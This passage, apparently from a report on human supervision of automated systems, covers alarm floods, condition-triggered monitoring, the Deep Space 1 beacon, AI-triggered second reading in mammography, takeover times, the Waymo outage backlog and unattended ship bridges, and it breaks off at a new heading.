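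During an upset, the target is no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. Above that rate, the plant is in an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The centre wants floods to take up less than 1 per cent of operating time. The upset limit is a compromise. The centre estimates that each alarm takes ten minutes of work, so ten alarms take an hour and 40 minutes. The figures come from older industry standards, including the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an engineering equipment users' association. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that a new edition, with material on remote sites, appeared in December 2024.

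One of the best-known alarm floods happened at the Milford Haven refinery. An electrical storm disturbed the plant in the morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep it running before it exploded and injured 26 people. According to the regulator's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That rate, one alarm every 2.4 seconds, was 25 times the limit for an upset. If each alarm had taken ten minutes to handle, the two operators would have needed 23 hours.

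The false-alarm formula assumes that each alert is a separate event, so it does not describe an alarm flood, in which one fault pushes dozens of readings past their limits within minutes. Nearly every alarm in a flood may be accurate, as on the tanker that blacked out after somebody pressed a fuel-pump button, but the operator still cannot tell which one matters. HSE also noted that the control panel graphics at Milford Haven gave no proper overview of the process, so operators who gave up on the alarms had little other information to use.

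Designers can reduce alarm floods by combining related alarms, or by keeping a short list of key alarms on display when the rest become unusable. Both measures require someone to decide in advance which alarms are related and which are important. A fault that connects parts of the plant in a way nobody considered can still produce a flood, and the one informative alarm may not be on the list.

### Calling on events or by the clock

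Control engineers have mathematically compared scheduled and condition-triggered monitoring, though by controllers rather than people. A digital controller normally samples a signal at fixed intervals, but it can instead sample only when the signal passes certain limits. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) shows that the second method performs better in some simple systems.

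In the simplest case, a quantity drifts at random, with its variance growing by one unit an hour, and a person who steps in can reset the quantity to zero.

With a visit every four hours, the variance climbs from 0 to 4 between visits and averages 2. If the person instead comes only when the quantity reaches +2 or −2, the average number of visits is the same, because this random drift takes d² hours on average to move a distance d from zero, and so four hours to move 2. The average squared error is then d²/6, or about 0.67, which is a third of the error with scheduled visits. The quantity also never gets further than 2 from zero, whereas just before a scheduled visit it is further than that about 32 per cent of the time.

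Triggered calls come at irregular intervals, some minutes apart and others after a day of quiet. An organisation therefore cannot plan the work or safely give one person many systems, because their calls may coincide. Åström and Bernhardsson (2003) acknowledge in *Systems with Lebesgue sampling* that irregular timing also makes the mathematics harder.

Condition-triggered supervision moves the watching from a person to a sensor without reducing it, so its advantage depends on the sensor measuring the relevant quantity all the time. If the sensor sticks at zero, or the failure affects something it doesn't measure, nobody is called, whereas a person who visits every four hours still has some chance of noticing. Adding occasional scheduled visits to a trigger makes supervision slightly less efficient but limits how long a problem can go without anyone looking. These visits are most valuable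 for failures that don't match any trigger.

### When silence is ambiguous

If an alarm system stays quiet, the machine may be healthy, the trigger may have missed a failure, or the alarm system itself may have failed. As long as the trigger from the earlier example works, silence lowers the chance of a failure from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. But some faults are serious enough to disable the alarm system, and those are the ones for which an alert matters most. If half of all failures also cut the power or the radio link that would carry the alert, silence lowers the chance only to about one in 2,000.

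A heartbeat signal removes some of this ambiguity. The system sends a regular message to show that it is running, and the person, or a timer that can call the person, reacts when the message fails to arrive. A broken heartbeat is therefore easier to notice than a broken alarm, because an alarm is normally silent even when it works.

Deep Space 1 tested this approach for future missions. Flight teams traditionally downloaded data from a probe daily or several times a week, and engineers spent many hours studying readings that were nearly always normal. Under the new arrangement, the probe would assess its own condition and send one of four radio tones. NASA JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* explains that a small antenna and a cheap receiver can pick up a tone, which leaves the large antennas of the Deep Space Network free for other missions.

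| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and nobody needs to download engineering data |
| Interesting | Something happened that is not urgent, such as a device resetting itself after an error |
| Important | The team must make contact within a certain time, for example because the memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | A critical component has failed and the probe cannot recover by itself |
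| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna is not pointing at Earth, or a fault has stopped the tone |

Without the nominal tone, operators could not tell a healthy probe from a dead one. The probe was to send its tone at a set time for 30 to 60 minutes a day, because a continuous tone would have taken power from the ion engine. Condition-triggered supervision here therefore depends on a scheduled check, though one that takes very few resources.

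The team was reducing its full data downloads to one a week. When the probe met a fault it could not correct, it went into standby and shut down its engine, and the team might not find out for a week. The mission could lose only a few weeks of thrust and still reach its asteroid. A daily tone would cut the longest wait to about a day.

Sherwood and colleagues also describe how the heartbeat could fail on a healthy probe. An oscillator set the tone's frequency, and its temperature changed when the probe turned to take navigation pictures. The frequency could then drift by more than 6 hertz a second, too fast for the detector on the ground when the signal was weak, and the result would have been "no tone". Their remedy was to wait about four hours after taking pictures. Engineers had tested the beacon software before launch only to make sure that it did not interfere with anything else. Later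 tests revealed problems that kept it switched off until they could upload a new version, planned for February 1999.

A nominal tone shows that the probe has power, its antenna points at Earth and the beacon software is running. The probe may still have a fault that crosses none of the limits engineers chose. The team had also separated the beacon from the probe's main fault-protection system during a redesign. Standby still produced the urgent tone, but the two middle tones depended on simple high and low limits, which Sherwood and colleagues considered much cruder than the fault-protection logic. They recommended that future missions fully integrate the two systems.

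### A trigger in breast screening

The best measurements of a trigger that allocates human attention come from medicine. In the Swedish breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every scan, and a score of 10 triggered a reading by a second radiologist.

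The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, which implies that about 12 per cent of scans went to a second reader. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

Detecting more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, so the trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers.

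The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and the upper end of the interval, an increase of 18 per cent, is just inside that margin. The AI arrangement is therefore unlikely to be much worse at preventing interval cancers, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that it is better.

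Sensitivity, the hit rate h, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so f was 1.5 per cent. The base rate in the AI group, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, was about 8 per 1,000. The formula implies that about 30 per cent of the women called back for more tests in the AI group had cancer, compared with about 25 per cent in the standard group. Most callbacks in both groups were false alarms, which the programme accepts because a missed cancer does much more harm than a second appointment.

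It is difficult to credit the trigger with these gains. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, which may explain the extra cancers detected even if the sorting contributed nothing. And the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, though each such cancer counts as a success in the sensitivity figure.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate retrospective study, gives an idea of how the trigger performs by itself. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening and 45.0 per cent of those that surfaced later. If the first figure held in MASAI, about 13 per cent of the cancers found at screening, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, were in scans that scored 9 or less. Only one radiologist read each of these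 scans. If nobody had read them, the number of missed cancers would have risen by roughly half, from 1.55 to about 2.4 per 1,000.

That single reader is not fully independent of the software. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer, though these were small or not randomised.

Sánchez also reviews a trial of screening for diabetic eye disease in which no specialist checked the software's results at the point of care. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the eye disease. In ordinary use, the software would report the other 12.8 per cent of cases as clear, and nothing in its output would prompt a doctor to look again.

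## From the call to effective human control

Even when an alert works as designed, a person must still get to the controls, read the displays, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. An attentive watcher has done much of this before the trouble starts. Someone who was asleep or busy with other work has to start from nothing while the situation gets worse.

### Arriving without the history

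A person who is called in may begin with no situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on around the system and what is likely to happen next. They can get the current readings from the displays fairly quickly, but the events that led up to the call are harder to recover and may explain the situation.

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky was carrying 1,373 people down the Norwegian coast into a storm. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, pieces together a probable account from interim reports and press coverage. Between five and nine in the morning, the four diesel generators raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, and each cleared within seconds. No more followed until 13:37. The generators then began to shut themselves down to avoid damage, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion close to land.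 The engine crew took about half an hour to restart them, and by then the ship was ten minutes from running aground.

The morning's alarms suggest that the oil was already low and was sloshing about as the ship moved. An engineer who saw only the afternoon's alarms might have looked for a sudden fault instead. With roughly 40 minutes, the crew had time for some wrong guesses, but not many.

Porathe proposes a screen for remote operators who have just answered an alarm. A symbol shows the type of problem, for example another ship approaching on the port bow. A shrinking pie chart shows how long the operator has before the automation acts by itself. The screen also shows the weather, the automation's analysis and its proposed manoeuvre, with alternatives the operator can click to choose. On Viking Sky, one alternative might have been to postpone the engine shutdown.

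Porathe acknowledges that designing such a screen for every alarm is difficult because the automation must first interpret the situation correctly. After a novel failure, the screen may clearly describe the wrong problem. Someone called in by the alarm also has less reason to doubt that description than someone who watched the trouble develop.

### How long people need

Ships' masters have long worked on call. A junior officer often keeps the watch and calls the master to the bridge when something goes wrong, so from the master's point of view the ship runs by itself until then. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about these calls. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough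 to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

| Call | Average time needed | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The averages suggest a margin of at least five minutes, but a master who needed ten minutes would miss the average deadline for a stressful call. In ten minutes, a ship doing 18 knots covers three nautical miles. The masters also gave these figures from memory, and those whose calls ended in disaster may be less likely to answer a survey, so the least time any master had was probably shorter than the survey shows.

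The survey gives some idea of what a person loses when called by a machine instead of a colleague. In the 37 most stressful cases, masters rated the officer's handover effective 27 times and the bridge alarms effective 18 times. They rated the alarms completely ineffective 11 times and the handover only once. An officer can answer questions and mention something odd that no alarm covers. An airline pilot woken from a rest can usually ask a colleague too, but a person called to an unattended bridge has only the instruments.

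Wróbel and colleagues also noticed that the masters who named fire as their most stressful call had not mentioned it earlier, when asked for the usual reasons for calls. A designer who based the triggers on those earlier answers could have left out fire, even though the masters knew about it.

Drivers have much less time. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) cites driving experiments by Lu, Coster and de Winter indicating that seven seconds may be enough to take over a car safely. Wróbel and colleagues cite other studies that suggest it takes 20 seconds or more, even for someone already at the controls. These estimates may differ partly because the studies define taking over differently. According to earlier research summarised by the driving researcher Sanna Pampel, people can steady a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but they make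 better tactical decisions with a longer handover.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Even if it had alerted its driver immediately, a driver who needed seven seconds to catch up with the situation would have been 1.4 seconds too late. Someone already watching the road does not need that time.

### The constrained-autonomy condition

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how early the call comes. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, a Norwegian researcher on autonomous ships, has made this comparison into a condition for leaving a system unwatched. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Rødseth, 2018), he calls a system "constrained autonomous" if it can detect that it will exceed its limits and alert the operator before it needs help. Rødseth and Wennersberg later wrote the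 condition as an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

D > R

The maximum response time, R, is the longest the operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The minimum deadline, D, is how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. Rødseth and Wennersberg think R is very likely less than a minute for a person in a remote operations centre. They suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep on board with no backup ashore. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, and Porathe thinks a remote operator who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes than seconds.

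The condition means that a system must call for help while it can still cope. If people could leave it unattended up to the limit of its abilities, they would have to take over instantly when it passed that limit. The operational envelope for running unattended must therefore be smaller than the range of conditions the automation can handle. Rødseth and Wennersberg use "operational envelope" more broadly, to include conditions that the ship handles with human help. They require the operator to pay continuous attention when the system cannot determine its own deadline, even if the automation is steering well.

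For example, a ship might travel at 15 knots at night with its crew asleep, in waters where the designers assume that no other ship goes faster. Two ships heading straight for each other would then close at up to 30 knots, or one nautical mile every two minutes. Suppose the radar reliably detects ships at 14 miles, and avoiding action must start while they are still 2 miles apart. If the screen is empty, another ship needs at least 24 minutes to cover the 12 miles between those distances. D is therefore 24 minutes, which is longer than the R of 20 minutes, so the crew can sleep.

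Now heavy rain reduces the radar's reliable range to 8 miles. D falls to 12 minutes, which is enough for a shore operator who needs one minute but too little for a sleeping crew. If the system predicts the loss of range 20 minutes ahead, it can wake the crew in time. But if it does not detect the loss, it keeps calculating a deadline of 24 minutes and does not wake them. When a ship appears at 8 miles, the alarm sounds immediately. The last safe moment to turn is 12 minutes later and the collision happens at 16 minutes, but the crew is not ready to take over until 20.

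The condition appeared to hold throughout because the software compared R with an incorrect value of D. The assumption about speed could cause a similar error even with no loss of range. A ferry approaching at 25 knots would shorten the deadline in clear weather to 18 minutes. If the radar never detected the other ship, no alarm would sound, and the software would still calculate that the crew had 24 minutes to spare. The inequality is a useful standard for failures the system can predict, but it cannot guarantee a warning of a novel failure, which may leave the calculated deadline unchanged.

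In 2018, Rødseth wrote that it was not yet clear how easily designers could identify the necessary limits, and that he and his team had not studied whether the arrangement helped operators. Functions based on deep learning, such as recognising objects at sea, are especially difficult because nobody can define the limits of their abilities in advance. He suggested basing limits on conditions that are easier to measure, such as the weather and the number and distance of nearby ships, and leaving the rarest and possibly unforeseeable cases to a person.

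These coarse limits can protect against some novel failures because they don't require the system to recognise the failure. If the rules put an officer on the bridge in fog or near the coast, the officer is there even for failures that nobody listed. The engineers of the 1960s who went back on watch in narrow waters provided the same protection. But the limits don't help outside those conditions, so a novel failure on a clear night in the open ocean still happens while the crew is asleep.

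A system also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. Rødseth describes states that the ship enters when the operator doesn't respond in time, with last resorts such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion, but points out that no state is completely safe for a ship in all circumstances. Viking Sky illustrates this, because stopping an engine protects the engine from damage but can endanger a ship that needs power to stay off the rocks.

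### Taking over with and without a warning

Most of these response times are measured from the moment the system calls for a human. In the UK government's study *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, for example, 97 people drove simulated motorway journeys through roadworks or congestion that was clearing, both designed to trigger a planned takeover request. Such an experiment cannot show what people do when the automation fails to call them.

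Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested both situations with 32 people in a ship simulator. Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected the critical event and passed control to them, and then with a takeover, which they had to initiate after detecting the event themselves. Participants monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one or three vessels, and had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Only some had a decision support system.

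Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Navigators and video-game players performed about equally well overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but changed performance only slightly. However, in an earlier version with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that monitoring time combined with time pressure affected performance, so half an hour of watching may still do harm. Since everyone did the handover first, practice may also have made the unannounced takeover easier.

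*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the effects, using data from what appears to be the same experiment. In the scenario, a small passenger ferry crossing a canal in Trondheim stopped automatically to let one boat pass, which put it in the path of another. If the participant did not take control, the other boat hit the ferry. The table gives the share of takeovers that came before time ran out.

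| Time available | Workload | With a takeover request | Without a takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One ferry or three | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% |

In the 20-second condition, a request raised the share of timely takeovers from about 38 to 88 per cent, averaged over the two workloads. Reducing the workload from three ferries in heavy traffic to one in light traffic made an equally large difference. Available time (p < 0.0001), the request (p = 0.007) and workload (p = 0.035) all had statistically significant effects on takeover time. But with 32 people divided among eight combinations, each combination had only a few trials, so the 0 per cent is not a precise estimate.

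Some participants took control before the deadline, but when a boat was already too close. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still farther from each boat than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. Everyone who had 60 seconds took control before the deadline. In the statistical model built from the results, however, only 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available, and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the ferry collided after the participant had taken over.

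The participants who received no request had instructions to keep watching the screens, so their results are closer to those of continuous supervision with a trigger that does not fire than to those of on-call supervision. A person on call in another room would have had no reason to look at the ferry and would presumably have scored zero even with 60 seconds.

This is useful evidence about w, the share of novel failures that a full-time watcher catches. The watchers caught every failure that the automation did not announce when they had a minute to respond, but none when they had 20 seconds and three ferries to watch. A boat on a collision course is a familiar hazard and plainly visible on the display, so these results probably overstate how often watchers would notice kinds of failure they had never considered.

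### When many systems call at once

The calculations so far assume that the operator is free to respond. A remote operations centre saves labour partly by giving one person several ships. MUNIN, an early research project on unmanned ships, envisaged up to six per operator, with other staff available for complex incidents. If each ship needs the operator 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when one ship calls, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of the other five already needs attention. A centre could probably manage this with a few extra staff.

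But ships in the same area can meet the same weather, and ships with the same software can share the same fault. Suppose heavy rain reaches all six ships together, and each calls the operator with the 12 minutes of warning calculated above. The operator needs one minute to understand each problem and five more to deal with it. He takes control of the first ship after 1 minute and the second after 7, but he doesn't reach the third until 13 minutes, which is too late, or the last until 31. The constrained-autonomy condition held for each ship on its own, but it fails for four of the six when they call together.

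The machinery on Viking Sky had a similar weakness. Having four generators protects a ship well if any one of them breaks down, but all four were low on oil in the same heavy sea. Porathe writes that nobody had expected them all to be affected at once.

Porathe suggests giving each operator a readiness level, so that the automation can adjust its behaviour to the operator's expected response time. A ship could then call earlier when its operator was busy. This would help with a port entrance or a crowded strait, which planners can schedule, but not with a sudden surge that the system cannot predict.

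Robotaxis have already had such a surge. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) says that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions when a car encounters a particular situation. On Saturday 20 December 2025, power failures in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), videos showed several of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

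Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that they created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The 7,000 figure includes only successful crossings, so it doesn't show how often a car got stuck.

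Queueing arithmetic explains how a service can cope easily every day and then fail within minutes. In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, each car requests help once every five hours on average, so about two requests arrive each minute. Four assistants, who take an average of one minute per request, can handle four a minute. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 5 seconds, and 83 per cent of cars don't wait at all.

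Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask for help once for every 30 minutes of driving. Requests arrive at 20 a minute, but the assistants can still answer only four. After ten minutes, about 136 cars have stopped, and the next one to ask will wait about 34 minutes. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, with 480 of the 600 cars stopped and each waiting two hours for help. To keep up with the initial surge, the company would need more than 20 assistants, over five times its usual number, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

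Stopped cars can also make each request take longer to resolve. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move one car before freeing another. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as independent. If each request in the example took two minutes instead of one, the number of stopped cars would eventually reach 540.

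Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He thought the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. On that view, the triggers worked, because the cars detected their uncertainty and called for help. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but hundreds of cars stopping together block traffic across a city.

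A backlog may make answers worse as well as slower. Assistants who have confirmed dozens of safe crossings in a row may grow complacent, and a long queue adds pressure to answer quickly. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

During the blackout, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported in January 2026 that the company was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars call for human help less often as a result, the queue will be shorter in the next blackout, but people will also check fewer crossings. The update is specific to power cuts, but a flood could produce the same surge of calls, and a failure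 of the mobile network could stop the calls from getting through.

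## Ships: attended and unattended bridges compared

Cargo ships have run with nobody in the engine room since the 1960s, but an officer still stands watch on the bridge day and night. Some equipment makers and shipowners now want to let that officer leave when the ship is alone on a calm ocean. *B0* (Lehtovaara and Tervo, 2018), whose name extends an existing scale of bridge crews, sets out the idea for ABB, an engineering company that sells ship automation.

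| Status | People on the bridge | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | Officer of the watch, lookout and helmsman | Special conditions |
| B2 | Officer of the watch and lookout | Night, good conditions |
| B1 | Officer of the watch | Day, good conditions |
| B0 | Nobody | Proposed for open water in good conditions |

### When the officer may leave

An officer crossing an ocean in clear weather may spend a whole watch without touching any equipment, looking at the radar and out of the window to check that nothing is there. Lehtovaara and Tervo argue that this dulls the officer's attention and that the time would be better spent on rest or other work. They expect owners to keep unattended bridges off passenger ships, as owners generally do with unattended engine rooms.

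The officer could leave the bridge if the weather was good, visibility was clear, the radio was quiet, and the engine room was fit to run unattended. There also had to be no land or other fixed object ahead, and no other ship on course to pass too close too soon. Before leaving, the officer had to test the navigation equipment and alarms, check that all these conditions held, and record the check in the ship's log.

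If a condition for leaving the bridge unattended stops holding, an alarm calls the officer back, with the captain as backup. A bridge alarm doesn't automatically wake the engineer, but an engine fault serious enough to end unattended running calls both an engineer and the officer, because whoever is legally responsible for the ship has to decide when it is safe to leave the bridge again.

Most engine-room alarms detect a particular fault, such as low oil pressure. Several of the B0 triggers instead detect the end of a calm situation. If a camera detects land on the horizon ahead, the system calls the officer, whether the ship is there because of a steering fault, a wrong chart or a mistake nobody anticipated. Lehtovaara and Tervo also want microphones that can detect exceptional noises. Such triggers could catch some novel failures, if they disturb the calm in a way a camera, radar or microphone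 can detect. A container floating just below the surface would probably set off none of them, although an officer on watch at night would probably miss it too.

Requiring at least two independent sources for every measurement can still leave a blind spot, because both sources can work perfectly and miss the same object. A small wooden boat may reflect radar poorly and carry no transmitter to broadcast its position, so neither the radar nor the traffic display would show it, though a camera might in daylight.

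### How much empty sea

By the usual formula for the radar horizon, a ship with a radar aerial 30 metres above the water can detect another ship 30 metres tall at about 24 nautical miles. If the two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, they have just under 50 minutes before they meet. Lehtovaara and Tervo put the range of a ship's radar at up to 96 nautical miles, which would give 3 hours and 12 minutes, but in most encounters the curve of the Earth would hide the other ship at that distance.

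They suggest that the clear distance required around the ship could be fixed, or could depend on its speed and the longest reaction time allowed. The simplest version multiplies the speed at which the two ships close by the reaction time, then adds room to manoeuvre. For a ship doing 15 knots that needs 2 miles to manoeuvre, this gives:

| Time allowed for the officer to take over | Clear range if other ships do up to 15 knots | Clear range if other ships do up to 25 knots |
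|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.5 miles | 5.3 miles |
| 10 minutes | 7 miles | 8.7 miles |
| 20 minutes | 12 miles | 15.3 miles |
| 30 minutes | 17 miles | 22 miles |

An officer doing paperwork next to the bridge therefore needs much less empty sea around the ship than a sleeping officer, for whom Rødseth and Wennersberg suggested allowing 20 minutes. But the arrangement is mainly meant to let the officer sleep. The more rest it allows, the fewer stretches of ocean are empty enough to qualify, and the longer a wrong reading can go unnoticed.

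The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a Korean group's study, announced in June 2026, of when an ore carrier that can load 325,000 tonnes needs an officer on the bridge. Polaris Shipping, which operates the ship, will decide this using its own operating data and the crew's response times. Avikus, a navigation-software company, will work out the technical requirements, and the classification society ABS will assess the safety of the design. Operating data can show how often the sea is empty enough to leave the bridge unattended, but they are less useful for finding hazards the ship has never encountered.

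The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN is leading a broader project, ALERT, which aims to cut the total hours officers spend on watch. Two earlier projects changed the watch schedule without cutting those hours, and conditions on board did not improve significantly, according to MARIN's *Alert*. The ALERT researchers will define the triggers and design a display that helps a returning officer understand the situation, allowing for the time the officer needs to think clearly again. They will then test both in simulators and collect comments from crews at sea. The three-year project began in Marseille on 9 April 2026, according to SWZ Maritime (2026), and the team has started by analysing officers' tasks on the bridge. That is a sensible place to start, but an officer asked to list the tasks of a watch may not think to include noticing an unfamiliar vibration.

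### Eight navigators in a simulator

Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues (2026), in *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges*, report one of the first experiments to directly compare a continuously manned bridge with a periodically unmanned one (B0). Eight experienced navigators worked through four realistic scenarios in a full-mission simulator of a ship's bridge. The researchers recorded the navigators' performance, workload ratings and situation awareness, and interviewed them after the scenarios.

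All three measures were broadly similar in the two conditions, though navigators in the B0 condition may have been better at projection, or anticipating what would happen next. In interviews, however, navigators raised concerns about trusting the automation, detecting failures and regaining awareness of the situation quickly after an alarm. Kaarstad and colleagues conclude that B0 may be feasible under limited operating conditions if designers take care over alarms, training and the way people work with the automation. They call the findings tentative because the sample was small.

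The hint about projection would fit Lehtovaara and Tervo's 2018 claim, made without evidence, that a team warned of an approaching danger will be more alert than one that has watched it build up slowly. It could also be chance, because when researchers compare two conditions on several measures, one measure will often favor one condition by luck.

A trial with eight people can reveal a large difference or an obvious flaw in a display, but a finding of "broadly similar" does not rule out a difference that would matter at sea. Even if seven of the eight had done better on the manned bridge, the result would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 7 per cent of the time if the two arrangements were equal. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If each of eight navigators answered one call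 and none made a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 calls in a row without a serious mistake.

The result also depends heavily on whether an alarm sounds for each problem. Without one, an absent navigator has no reason to return, so the manned bridge should do much better, unless the person there also misses the problem. Similar overall results are easiest to explain if alarms sounded for the problems that mattered, and they are not evidence that an unattended bridge copes with failures that raise no alarm. To test that, an experimenter would have to disable an alarm without telling the navigators, much as Veitch and colleagues withheld the takeover request in some of their ferry scenarios.

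Simulator tests may overstate how well people perform on both attended and unattended bridges. Volunteers know that something will probably happen before the session ends, so those on watch are more alert than a watchkeeper three weeks into a Pacific crossing, and those acting as off-duty navigators are readier for a call than a navigator in deep sleep.

### Watchkeepers who are not watching

The officer on a manned bridge is alert in an experiment, but sometimes isn't on a real ship. In February 2015 the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland in the middle of the night. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer, who was alone on the bridge, had become inattentive after drinking alcohol.

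Most sizeable ships carry an alarm that detects when the officer on watch has stopped responding. Under the international standard, the officer must show activity, for example by pressing a button, at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes on the bridge. An alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds one sounds in the cabin of the captain or another officer. As with the heartbeat signal from a space probe, a missing signal indicates a problem, but here the signal comes from a person. At 15 knots, a ship travels three nautical miles in 12 minutes.

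Nobody had switched on the watch alarm on Lysblink Seaways, and someone had silenced the electronic chart's alarm for leaving the planned track. So the ship had a trigger that would probably have woken the captain, but it was not in use.

A watch alarm that is switched on can still miss a distracted officer, because pressing a button every few minutes shows that someone is awake but little about whether they are looking where the ship is going. In July 2018 the cargo ship Priscilla ran aground on the Pentland Skerries, off the north of Scotland, despite radio warnings from people ashore. Investigators found that the officer, alone on the bridge, had been watching videos on his phone.

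Frequent alarms can also impair human watchkeeping. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *When technology takes the night watch* describes a ship on which an alarm sounded every five minutes. Each time, the first officer had to turn away from the windows and walk to the back of the bridge to silence it. Eventually he stopped checking what the alarms meant. A four-hour watch would have 48 such interruptions, twice the rate that IChemE Safety Centre recommends for process plant operators, who don't also have to keep a lookout.

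These accidents are weaker evidence for an unattended bridge than they first appear. Both ships were close to land, where B0 would require an officer on the bridge, so the officer could still have drunk or watched videos. Supporters have to rely on an indirect benefit, that officers who sleep properly in mid-ocean will be more alert near the coast. Fatigue is a serious problem at sea, but drinking and phone use are different problems, and nobody has yet shown how much a few unattended nights would help.

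An attended bridge can carry the same cameras and alarms as an unattended one, so the comparison should be between triggers with an officer and triggers alone. Suppose the triggers lead to a rescue in 93 per cent of known failures, and an officer on watch independently catches 75 per cent of the rest, the figures used earlier for an alarm chain and for airline pilots. Triggers alone miss 7 per cent of known failures, and adding the officer reduces this to 1.75 per cent. If better rest let the officer catch 85 per cent instead of 75 near the coast, the misses there would fall from 1.75 to 1.05 per cent. Leaving the bridge unattended in mid-ocean to allow that rest would then reduce total misses only if there were more than 7.5 failures near the coast for each one in the open ocean.

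The ratio could well be that high, because coasts have rocks and traffic. But the calculation leaves out novel failures, and leaving the bridge unattended means missing any that an officer would have noticed. It also leaves out the long-term effects of fatigue on health and on the number of people willing to go to sea.

### Supervising from the shore

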